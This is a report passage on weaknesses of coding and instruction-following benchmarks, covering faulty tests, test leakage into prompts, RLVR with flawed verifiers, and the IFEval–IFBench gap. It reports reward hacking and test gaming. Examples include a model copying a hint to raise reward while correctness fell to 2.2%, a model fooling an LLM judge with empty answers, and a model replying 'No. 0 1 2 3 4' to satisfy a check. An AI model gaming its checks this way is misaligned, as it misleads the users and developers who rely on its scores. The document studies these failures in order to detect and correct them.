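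*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of weak tests. Yao and colleagues took 4,487 solutions that had passed five coding benchmarks and had a model write extra tests for each one, based on the task's stated requirements. They kept only tests that the reference solution passed, and a second model checked that each test was fair. The extra tests showed that 34.4% of the solutions violated a requirement. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written to avoid this weakness. Because the study examined only passing solutions, its corrections could only lower scores, whereas an audit of failures would raise some of them.

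### Whether corrections change scores and rankings

No study appears to have rescored models on BigCodeBench+, and the appendix gives no scores for the corrected tasks. In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) reran five models on HumanEval after correcting its prompts. Performance improved in Python but not significantly in Java. They mainly corrected spelling, grammar, formatting and unclear sentences, which are milder problems than a test that contradicts the task's description.

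*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often to expect such errors. The team wrote its own benchmark of Python tasks, and a member who hadn't written them tried to break each one. Of the first 138 drafts, 87 had at least one defect. In 59, a wrong program could pass the tests, and in 28, the tests required something the description didn't mention. After repairing the tasks, the team regraded 1,890 stored programs from seven models.

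The verdict changed for 170 programs, or 9%. Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the average score barely changed, from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst models doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 points, so the average score alone doesn't show how much the defects mattered.

The pass rates t and f also explain the wider gap. If a share g of a model's programs are correct, its score is

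tg + f(1 − g) = f + (t − f)g

so a difference between two models shrinks by a factor of t − f. Treating the corrected verdicts as the truth, the old tests passed about 95% of the correct programs and 50% of the wrong ones. The factor is then 0.45, which would shrink a gap of 23.7 points to 10.7, close to the 11.9 that Siddeeq and colleagues observed. (The models had written these programs from the corrected descriptions, so some of the old failures may reflect the change of wording.)

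The same formula supports the view that rankings remain valid despite faulty tests. If t and f are the same for every model and t is larger than f, a better model still gets a higher score. Two papers provide some evidence for this. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) reports lower pass rates for every model on tasks with problems in their tests, descriptions or set-up. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* removed 6.1% of BigCodeBench's tasks as unclear or faulty and found that the rankings before and after correlated at 0.88 to 0.99. But those rankings were based on errors in using libraries, not on pass@1, and most of the tasks BigCodeBench+ flagged must still have been in the set.

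Wang and colleagues, however, found that removing faulty tasks changed the order of models on public leaderboards. Some of those changes may mean little, because the top models' scores are often too close to rank even with perfect tests. For example, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) places 13 models in a joint leading group on SWE-bench Verified.

A more serious problem is that t and f can differ between models. A developer who trains on BigCodeBench's tests, or uses them to select programs, raises t on ambiguous tasks by favouring the test author's reading, and may raise f on tasks with weak tests. The resulting model can then outrank a better one that wasn't optimised for the benchmark. Rankings are therefore most trustworthy when none of the models were optimised for BigCodeBench, and least trustworthy when only some were.

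## Programs written or trained to pass known tests

In the earlier examples, the tests were used only to choose among finished programs. But a model can also read the tests before it writes a program, or learn from their results during training. In both cases the tests are the proxy, and the model can adapt to them.

### Showing a model the tests

Ben Sghaier and colleagues gave five models the 148 tasks in BigCodeBench's Hard subset under five conditions. The prompt contained no tests, all of the task's tests, or about half of them. Two further conditions showed all or half of the tests but told the model not to use them. The full suite then scored every program. The table gives pass@1 in per cent:

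| Model | No tests | All tests | All, use forbidden | Half | Half, use forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 42.6 | 39.9 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 29.7 | 31.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 29.1 | 27.0 |
| GPT5-nano | 24.4 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 39.5 | 37.8 |

Seeing all the tests at least doubled every model's pass rate, from 15.5–24.4% to 37.2–54.7%. Forbidding the models to use the tests barely changed the pass rates, which were then 37.8–56.8%. For Phi-4 and Ministral, the ban more than halved the number of lines changed from their programs written without tests, but it moved their pass rates by less than three points. A developer who wants tests to stay independent therefore has to keep them out of the prompt.

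The researchers also read the programs for more than 30 tasks where the conditions had produced very different code. Most often, the models had adopted the interpretation of the task used in the tests. Task 1137, for example, asks for a program that extracts data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, every model wrote code that expected an ordinary file path. With the tests, the models wrote code that handled only paths written as web-style addresses, the form used in the tests.

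Copying from the tests sometimes made the program wrong. In task 985, the program must raise an error if data is missing. OpenCoder's program did this when the model was given half of the tests. When given all of them, the model copied an empty structure from one test into its program, which then never raised the error. In other cases the program passed but was less well organised. Phi-4 divided its solution to task 310 into four smaller functions without the tests, but used at most one with them. On simple tasks the tests changed almost nothing. The researchers chose tasks with large differences, so the tasks they examined can't show how common each pattern is.

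### Writing to the tests or learning what the task means

The scores may be higher because the models wrote programs that fit the particular tests, or because they used the tests to work out what unclear descriptions meant. The second explanation could apply to many BigCodeBench tasks, since the BigCodeBench+ review found nearly half of the benchmark's descriptions ambiguous.

Results from the half-test condition suggest that visible tests also helped programs pass hidden ones. For all five models, showing half of the tests gave between 60% and 64% of the gain from showing all of them. If seeing a test helped a program pass only that test, a program that would otherwise fail could pass the whole suite only when every test it would have failed was visible. If the visible half is random, this would happen at most half of the time, so half of the tests would give at most half of the gain.

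This evidence is weak, though. The excess is only three to five tasks per model, and it could disappear if the visible tests were more informative than the others or if "half" often meant three tests out of five.

Ben Sghaier's team scored programs only on the whole suite, which combines visible and hidden tests. Every program that passed must have passed the hidden tests too, but some would have done so even if the models had seen no tests. A separate score for the hidden tests would be more useful. That score wouldn't improve if the models only fitted the visible tests, whereas a clearer understanding of the task should improve results on both.

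Even a higher score on the hidden tests wouldn't show that the programs had become more useful, because all the tests reflect the same author's assumptions. In task 1137, a program that accepts only web-style addresses could pass every hidden test and still fail for a user who types an ordinary path. OpenAI describes a similar problem with tests from real software projects. Developers write those tests to check one specific change, so they can be too strict for judging whether other programs solve the task.

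Rewriting the task description without showing any tests would better distinguish the explanations. *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2026) uses a related design. It takes tasks that a model always failed from BigCodeBench and two other benchmarks, uses the test results to revise each prompt until the model succeeds, and compares the original and revised prompts to see what was missing. If clearer prompts alone raised the pass rate as much as visible tests do, missing information would explain the gain. The revised prompts could still reveal the test author's arbitrary preferences, so a person would have to judge whether a user would want each added detail.

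Many descriptions are ambiguous, and the models often adopted the tests' interpretation, so the gain probably came more from the tests clarifying the descriptions than from the models fitting individual tests. But some of what the models learned was only the test author's preference.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Training a model on a verifier's results (RLVR) can have a more lasting effect, because it changes what the model writes when it is shown no tests. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse the case where the verifier accepts some wrong answers but never rejects a correct one.

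Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, which is also the average reward, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then

p_G = p × (1 − q)

Training raises p, which helps, but q may rise too. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls during some part of training if and only if, at some moment,

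p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. For example, if the verifier accepts 60% of answers and 30% of those are wrong, 42% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 70%, correctness rises to 45.5% when 35% of accepted answers are wrong, but falls to 38.5% when 45% are wrong.

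Their main proposition gives the condition for q to grow:

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

G stands for correct answers, H for wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and N for rejected answers. Each s is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the log probability of that group fastest. The dot product of two directions is positive if they broadly agree and negative if they broadly oppose each other.

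The second term is never negative. It grows with q because wrong answers influence training more when they already receive more of the reward. The first term depends on how the model represents the task. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. If it is negative enough, it stops q from growing.

The simplest case has one answer of each kind and a separate parameter for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so q grows only if more than half of the accepted answers are already wrong. In a real model the answers share parameters, so the threshold can be higher or lower than half. In the researchers' small simulations, correctness rose throughout when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

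These results describe an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. To test them on a language model, Moya and colleagues gave Qwen2-0.5B the task of replacing six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint in which only that pair was correct, so copying the hint earned full reward.

Over 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The researchers had deliberately induced this failure by first training the model on examples that copied the hint. About 56% of its accepted answers were already wrong when reinforcement learning began. The experiment shows that the effect can occur in a language model, but not how often it occurs in ordinary training.

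### Correcting the reward with audits

Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor can't detect the problem from the training record alone, because the rewards, answers and parameters would be the same whether every accepted answer was correct or some were wrong. A person who reads the programs can do better by using knowledge that isn't built into the verifier.

Their correction uses audits to check whether accepted answers are correct. Each update includes an adjustment that makes the wrong answers found by audits less likely. In the full version of the method, the researchers first remove any part of the adjustment that would change overall acceptance. Acceptance then keeps growing as before, so any fall in accepted errors must come with a rise in correct answers.

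The full method reached 97.2% correctness when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were audited, about 72 answers per run. The simpler version, which leaves the adjustment as it is, did about as well in the end, with 98.4% and 96.1%. The full method mainly helped earlier in training. After five rounds with full auditing, it had reached 85.0% on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the simpler version.

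For code, an audit could be a fuller test suite or a review by a programmer. Either could make mistakes, while the audits in this experiment were always right. Code can also be wrong in many more ways than this task allows, so 72 audits would probably not be enough.

### Which errors training makes worse

Faulty tests don't always cause a decline. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two sets of copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on the same 250 MBPP tasks. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, for one set and from roughly a hundred extra tests per task for the other. Zhang then scored both sets on held-out tasks using the extra tests.

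The copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other set, but their held-out pass rate was only 0.20 points lower. Zhang's upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points. Both sets improved on the starting model by about two points. Reward on the weak tests therefore greatly overstated progress, but training on them did not noticeably reduce it.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 48% were truly wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or differences in convention.

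The errors didn't spread partly because of how this training compares programs. The model writes eight programs for a task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Correct and wrong programs earn the same reward if they pass, so training favours wrong programs alone only when every passing program is wrong. Judged by the extra tests, this happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the share of rewarded programs containing them didn't grow. But these were small models trained for 400 steps, and a larger model or a longer run might behave differently.

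Moya's model had a shortcut that worked on every prompt, while MBPP's weak tests accept different mistakes on different tasks. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that this distinction matters more than how often a verifier is wrong. In one study they describe, a model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of its training questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted any answer that contained a certain word, and the model's accuracy dropped to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. A model can learn to produce a word, but it can't learn to trigger a random error. (Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the pattern may not hold as well for others.)

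Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that a more natural flaw can have the same effect. They trained models to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. One proxy reward checked only whether the reasons a model gave were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. After training on this proxy, the proxy reward was 0.94, but the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67 because the models added irrelevant reasons. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87. Training on code carries a similar risk if one general habit satisfies weak tests across many tasks.

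### Training on rules or on a judge's verdict

A developer could replace or supplement a rule-based verifier with a judge, but this creates other problems. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers that rule-based verifiers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, because they rejected some that were written differently from the reference. They rejected more correct answers when the answers came from stronger models.

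Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based verifier alone or with a judge that gave a second opinion on rejected answers. Using an ordinary small model as the judge raised the average score on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. Fine-tuning that judge made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the model trained with it reached only 55.6% at its best. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers did not rise and later fell steeply. The model had learned to get the judge to accept answers with no mathematical content.

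Another judge, trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning, didn't have this problem. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore poor evidence that it is safe to use as a reward. The developer also has to compare the judge's verdicts on the model's latest answers with a more trusted measure during training.

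The results apply only partly to code. Gupta and Joshi note that rules for checking mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. A judge that reviews only rejected programs would miss the wrong programs that passed.

### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed

The strongest evidence on whether test-passing code is good enough to use comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Their decisions are the more trusted measure of quality, for which the tests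 are a proxy.

METR's figures imply that the maintainers would have accepted about 37% of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches they reviewed, even though the projects had already merged all of them, so their standards were strict or inconsistent. Adjusting for this by dividing by 68% raises the AI models' rate to about 55%. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, but others broke different parts of the project or didn't fix the original problem.

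The comparison favours people in one respect, because developers can usually revise a patch after feedback, while the models had only one attempt. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

When tests check only part of what maintainers want, maintainers will reject some passing patches even if nobody has optimised for the tests, so this gap between test results and maintainers' decisions doesn't by itself show over-optimisation. If there were over-optimisation, maintainers would accept a smaller share of passing patches as more patches passed.

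METR found that the gap between the two scores widened by about 9.6 percentage points a year, but the evidence was weak, and the trend was smaller and no longer significant among models that were the best available at their release. The share of patches that passed the tests rose from about 32% to 66% in roughly 15 months, so the gap would have grown by about 12 points a year even if maintainers had always accepted 55% of passing patches. METR's results are therefore compatible with real progress that the tests overstate by a steady proportion. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

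### Evidence of transfer from BigCodeBench

No known study trains or tunes a model on BigCodeBench and measures the result elsewhere. Researchers usually do the reverse. *Critique-Coder* (2025), for example, trains on another collection of programming problems and uses BigCodeBench as one of four outside tests. When BigCodeBench is the standard for judging the training, a higher score is evidence that the training transferred, but it doesn't show that optimising for BigCodeBench would transfer to anything else.

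Training on other coding tasks can transfer well. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's scores on all six benchmarks tested. Scores rose by 7.6 to 20 percentage points on the four benchmarks released after the researchers had collected the training data, so leaked test items are unlikely to explain those gains. The score on SWE-Bench Pro, one of the two benchmarks closest to the training tasks, rose by only 4.7 points.

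Some of the gains amount to only a few more tasks solved. On Terminal-Bench 4, for instance, the model went from solving none of 66 tasks to solving five. Four of the benchmarks used a set-up much like the one in training, but the model gained more than 14 points on the two that didn't. These results are good evidence of transfer to new tasks, but they don't show whether a maintainer would accept more of the trained model's code.

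## Learning IFEval's constraint types instead of instruction following

Developers seldom train on BigCodeBench, but many train on IFEval's constraints. They don't need the 541 test prompts for this, because IFEval's 25 constraint types are public, along with the program that checks each one. A developer can write any number of new prompts using the same types and reward a model for passing the same checks. The IFEval score is then a proxy for how well the model follows whatever instructions users give, including kinds that aren't on the list.

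### How a list becomes a training target

A developer can make training prompts much as IFEval's were made, by adding constraints from its list to ordinary requests and filling in new numbers or keywords. The checking programs then sort a model's answers into passes and failures. The developer can train the model to imitate the passing answers, to prefer them to the failing ones, or to earn a reward for each pass.

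Pyatkin and colleagues describe targeted synthetic data as the most common way to improve this skill. They give the example of Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B model, whose technical report describes combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

This method leaks no test items, but the model practises every type of constraint in the test. Its score could then rise because it has become better at following instructions in general, or because it has learned 25 separate habits, such as avoiding commas whenever a prompt mentions them. Testing it on more prompts built from the same 25 types can't show which explanation is right, since both predict a high score.

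### The gap between IFEval and IFBench

IFBench's 300 prompts use 58 new constraint types. Pyatkin's team collected some by asking people outside the team which constraints they had tried with language models, and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. The team kept only those that a Python program can check. People then confirmed that each constraint suited its request. One type requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another requires words whose lengths are all prime numbers. Eleven of the 58 are complete tasks with no separate request, such as counting from 10 to 50 but printing only the multiples of 7.

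Pyatkin and colleagues based their claim of overfitting on scores from 2025, when many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval but below 50% on IFBench. Some models have since passed 80% on IFBench. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. In May, Ai2 (2026), the research institute that released IFBench, listed scores of 77% to 78% for three Gemini models, 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and 54% to 59% for three Claude models. The ranking doesn't follow general capability. Claude Opus 4.7 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' overall index but scored about 20 points lower on IFBench.

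Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis thinks progress has been uneven because instruction-following rarely improves as a by-product of training on coding or tool use, which get most of the investment. Another possible reason is that some developers now train on constraints like IFBench's. This would be easy, because IFBench's checking programs are public and its makers also released IFTrain, a set of 29 further constraint types for training. If developers are doing this, IFBench has the same weakness as IFEval, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

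### Other explanations for the gap

The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores doesn't prove overfitting, because IFBench is also harder. A model that had never been trained on any constraints would probably fail less often when asked to write at least 400 words than when asked to use only words of prime length.

Some IFBench constraint types, such as putting every word on a new line, also go against ordinary writing habits. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested models on eight kinds of deliberately counter-intuitive instruction and reported significant failures even among models that do well on conventional ones. A model could therefore do badly on IFBench because it has learned conventional ways of writing, whether or not it has trained on IFEval's constraint types.

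Comparing gains instead of scores doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can gain two to five times as much on IFEval as on IFBench without practising IFEval's constraints. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward only for the correct final answer. The training included none of IFEval's constraints, but average success rates rose by 6.5 points on IFEval and 3.2 on IFBench for one model, and by 7.9 and 1.6 points for the other.

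Wei and colleagues also found a loss alongside those gains when they gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt. The share of IFEval prompts that the models passed at least once fell by 9.8 and 11.4 points, because the models had become more consistent, with more prompts that they always passed and more that they always failed. A developer who planned to use IFEval's checks to pick the best of 32 answers would have done better with the untrained models.

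### What happened when researchers varied the training

Controlled training runs are better evidence than comparisons between finished models, because the researchers know what each model was trained on. Pyatkin's team compared two training methods on the same 31,751 prompts. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of answers, here one that met every constraint and one that didn't. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), favours the model's above-average answers to each prompt. The team applied each method to two versions of TÜLU 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. One version had been trained only on example answers, and the other had also had general preference training.

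| Starting version | Benchmark | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.89 | 85.77 |
| Example answers only | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| With preference training | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.67 | 89.65 |
| With preference training | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

For the version with preference training, GRPO beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval but by only 1.3 on IFBench, so its extra success on familiar constraint types hardly carried over to new ones. The benchmarks' different difficulty doesn't explain this well. Points are usually harder to gain near the top of the scale, but the contrast remains when we compare odds, the number of passes for each failure. The odds after GRPO were 2.2 times those after DPO on IFEval (8.7 against 3.9), but only 1.06 times as high on IFBench.

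The other starting version gives a less striking result, with leads of 8.9 points on IFEval and 3.4 on IFBench. That ratio of about 2.6 to 1 is within the range that mathematics training alone produced. IFBench is also small, so 1.3 points is only four prompts. If the two models' results were unrelated, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points either way. It would be smaller if they passed mostly the same prompts, but the comparison still can't show precisely how much of the gain transferred.

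In another experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on all 29 IFTrain constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many were included. Training on a test's constraint types therefore improves the score on that test more than it improves performance on other types.

The number ranges used in the training constraints also affected IFEval scores. In one set of runs, these ranges didn't overlap with the test's. For example, a limit on sentences might be between 20 and 40 in training but between 1 and 20 in the test. These runs consistently scored lower than runs trained on the test's own ranges. Runs trained on wider ranges that included the test's scored as well as those trained on the test's own ranges, and often better.

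This suggests that the models had partly learned to handle particular numbers instead of the general rule. In the sentence example, though, the model may have done badly on short limits simply because it had never had to shorten an answer. Most ordinary answers have fewer than 20 sentences, so nearly all of them would meet a limit of 20 to 40. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a limit that every answer meets.

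Pyatkin's team also left out one category of constraint at a time. Removing length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores the most, while removing the rules on capital letters or formatting hardly mattered, and the model still reached 89.65%. The categories that mattered most were the ones where the starting model had the most room to improve. It passed 68.6% of the length checks and 79.3% of the keyword checks, compared with 82.9% for capitals and 94.2% for format. The small effect of removing capitals or formatting therefore doesn't show that practice on other constraints taught the model those skills.

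### Evidence that varied training transfers

Training on constraints can also improve performance on constraint types the model hasn't seen, especially when the training is varied. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts never have more than three and IFBench's never have more than two. A larger and more varied set of constraint types also helped.

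The paper's full method raised the preference-trained TÜLU model's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. (The introduction gives 45.9% for IFBench, but the tables list that figure for a different model.) The odds of passing rose by a factor of 2.8 on IFEval and 2.4 on IFBench, so by this measure most of the improvement carried over. However, the answers got worse in ways that neither benchmark measures.

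The gains on IFBench were uneven. The pass rate rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on rules about words, from 35.2% to 64.3% on formatting and from 13.3% to 36.7% on rules about sentences, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting.

Some of this is transfer to types that are very similar to those in training. One IFBench type, placing a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, is also in IFTrain, although the paper calls IFBench's types unseen. Others are close variants of IFTrain types. For example, IFBench requires ten palindromes instead of one, and it specifies the text to copy by word positions instead of character positions. Excluding the shared type and the close variants from the score would better show how far the skill extends.

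IFEval scores also failed to show which models did best on new constraint types. On IFEval, the final TÜLU model was only 2.6 points ahead of the GRPO run in the table, but on IFBench it was 14 points ahead. A Llama 3.1 8B model that was trained directly from the base version and reasoned before answering scored 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench, which put it four points behind the final TÜLU model on the familiar types but almost ten ahead on the new ones.

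Varying the form of the conversation had a similar effect. In some training prompts, the model had to rewrite an earlier answer to meet a constraint given in a later message. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 89.1% on IFEval and 45.9% on IFBench's ordinary prompts when trained on ordinary prompts alone, and 86.6% and 54.8% when trained on a mixture of both kinds. A developer choosing between the two versions by IFEval score would therefore have picked the one that did worse on IFBench.

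A more recent experiment suggests that the choice of constraints still matters a lot for small models. In *Strategy Accumulation and Guided Execution for Automated LLM Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plan and run the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using IFBench as the test. Without lessons from earlier experiments, the agents picked instruction-following data whose constraint types didn't overlap with IFBench's, and the model averaged 16.4% over three runs, down from 17.0% before training. With those lessons, the agents used a program to check the training data and added a reward for meeting constraints, and the best run reached 42.0%.

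The two conditions differed in several ways, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge they can't isolate the cause. The agents could also read the scoring script, though not the test prompts. If that script contained the checks for IFBench's 58 constraint types, the agents could have trained for those types directly, as developers did with IFEval's 25.

A model that learns to follow new types of constraint may still fail to follow the instructions people give in practice. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes IFEval's and IFBench's prompts as unrepresentative of what users of a deployed system ask for. Its own test of 1,000 prompts from a company's traffic contains more demands for JSON with particular fields, types and ranges of values, whereas IFEval's JSON constraint requires only valid JSON. *LIFT* (2026) points out that the constraints in both benchmarks apply to the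 whole answer, although a user might want a rule to apply to only one section.

### Small changes to familiar prompts

IFBench changes the types of constraint, whereas *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps IFEval's 25 types and makes small changes to the prompts. Its benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 groups, each containing one IFEval prompt and nine close variants called cousins. A language model wrote the cousins, and another checked that each was valid.

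The cousins in each group include three rewordings, three prompts with an extra formatting request, and three with a changed number or task. The extra request doesn't count towards the score. The measure, reliable@k, is strict:

reliable@k = 1 if all k answers in a group pass, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark's score is the average over all groups, so one failure in ten counts the same as ten failures.

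For example, one IFEval prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about how to sleep well, and a cousin prompt asks for around 450. Suppose a model usually writes about 520 words when asked for a blog post, whatever number the prompt gives, and that "around" means within 10%. Its usual length is enough to pass the original prompt, and would also pass a reworded version or one that asks for plain paragraphs. But it fails the cousin, which allows only 405 to 495 words. If the model passes the other nine prompts in the group, it has followed 90% of them, but its reliable@10 for the group is 0.

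A pilot experiment shows that real models have similar problems. Dong's team took 48 prompts with word limits and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Qwen3-8B's pass rate changed sharply between neighbouring values, and many prompts could fail when "at most 600" became "at most 610". Requests for "around" a given number of words were the hardest.

The team tested 46 models on the full benchmark. GPT-5 did best, but its score fell from 95.9% on IFEval to 78.4% on reliable@10, a relative drop of 18.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%, and Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, 61.8%, from 58.0% to 22.2%. The models' ranking also changed. Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval but seventh on reliable@10.

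### How much of the drop comes from the new prompts

Much of the drop is built into the measure. If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual score is higher because its failures were concentrated in certain groups. Dong and colleagues also ran four models ten times on each original prompt, with random sampling, and counted how often all ten answers passed:

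| Model | IFEval | Same prompt ten times | Ten cousins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

Repeating the same prompt accounts for 31% of Llama's drop and 52% to 58% of the other models' drops. The comparison is rough because the cousin scores come from greedy answers, which don't vary at random. The cousin prompts also tend to be harder, since the instructions for changing a number or task called for a harder version.

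A model that had overfitted to IFEval's wording would pass the original prompts more often than reworded ones. The reliable@k score can't show this directly, because it also falls when a model fails the original and passes its variants, but it does limit how large the gap could be. GPT-5 passed both prompts in 93.3% of pairs of an original and a reworded prompt, so its pass rate on the reworded prompts was at most 2.6 points below its IFEval score. For Qwen3-0.6B the limit is 10.5 points. Strong models therefore don't seem to depend much on the exact wording of IFEval's prompts.

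Llama 3.3 70B passed the original prompt and all three rewordings in 88.9% of groups, compared with 80.0% when the changes added formatting requests and 80.6% when they altered numbers or tasks. Results also varied by constraint type. Averaged over six leading models, requiring all ten prompts to pass lowered the pass rate by 3.1 points for adding a title, 35.7 for JSON and 41.0 for writing entirely in capitals.

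Before writing the cousin prompts, Dong's team had to repair 49 of IFEval's own prompts, about 9% of the benchmark. Five of these contradict the program that checks the answer. One, for example, asks for the letter "o" at least six times when the program requires fewer than six. Six others have constraints that no answer can meet, such as repeating a text that contains commas without using any commas. A model that followed every instruction it could would therefore fail about 11 of the original prompts. A score above 98% on the unrepaired benchmark would be a sign that a model had learned to satisfy the checks instead of the instructions.

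### Attempts to make models more consistent

Dong and colleagues tried to predict which prompts a model would fail, so that a user could rephrase them in advance. Asking the model how confident it was worked little better than guessing. A simple classifier based on the model's internal activity did better. Given one prompt the model followed and one it didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly about 76% of the time, which is still too low to rely on.

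Training helped when the prompts resembled the test prompts. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 6,600 additional cousins of IFEval's prompts, using passing answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen's reliable@10 score rose from 34.8% to over 45%, while training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, slightly lowered it. But the training cousins came from the same 541 prompts as the test cousins, and the team removed only exact duplicates, so the improvement may be specific to IFEval's prompts. A test on cousins of IFBench's prompts would show whether the model had become more consistent in general.

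Using more computation when answering also helped. Longer reasoning usually improved scores, particularly for GPT-5-mini, though it made Qwen3-32B worse. Drawing several samples had the largest effect. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B beat Llama 3.3 70B's single-answer score. The gains levelled off at about 12 samples.

That method counts a prompt as passed if any of the samples passes IFEval's check, so the result is an oracle score. The models could often write an answer that met the constraints, but finding it required IFEval's own checking program. A developer can use the same approach when a program can identify and check the constraints in a user's request. For other requests, the developer needs another way to choose among the samples, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable one may be hard to find.

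## Meeting the constraint at the expense of the answer

When Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request from IFBench without its constraint, the model wrote a full explanation, which three judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When they added the constraint that the answer must include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". IFBench's program accepted this answer because it contains five numbers, but the judges rated it 2.00.

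An answer like this raises the model's IFBench score without helping the user. In this research, the checks in IFBench or IFEval are the proxy, and the measure of true quality is usually a language model's rating of how well the answer handles the request. Those ratings have weaknesses too, so some results are more reliable than others.

### Frontier models and three OLMo 3 pairs

Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate frontier models' IFBench answers from 1 to 10 only on how well they answered the request, ignoring the added constraint. Every frontier model scored well when its prompt contained only the request. Adding the constraint lowered every model's ratings, and the models that met the most constraints had the largest drops.

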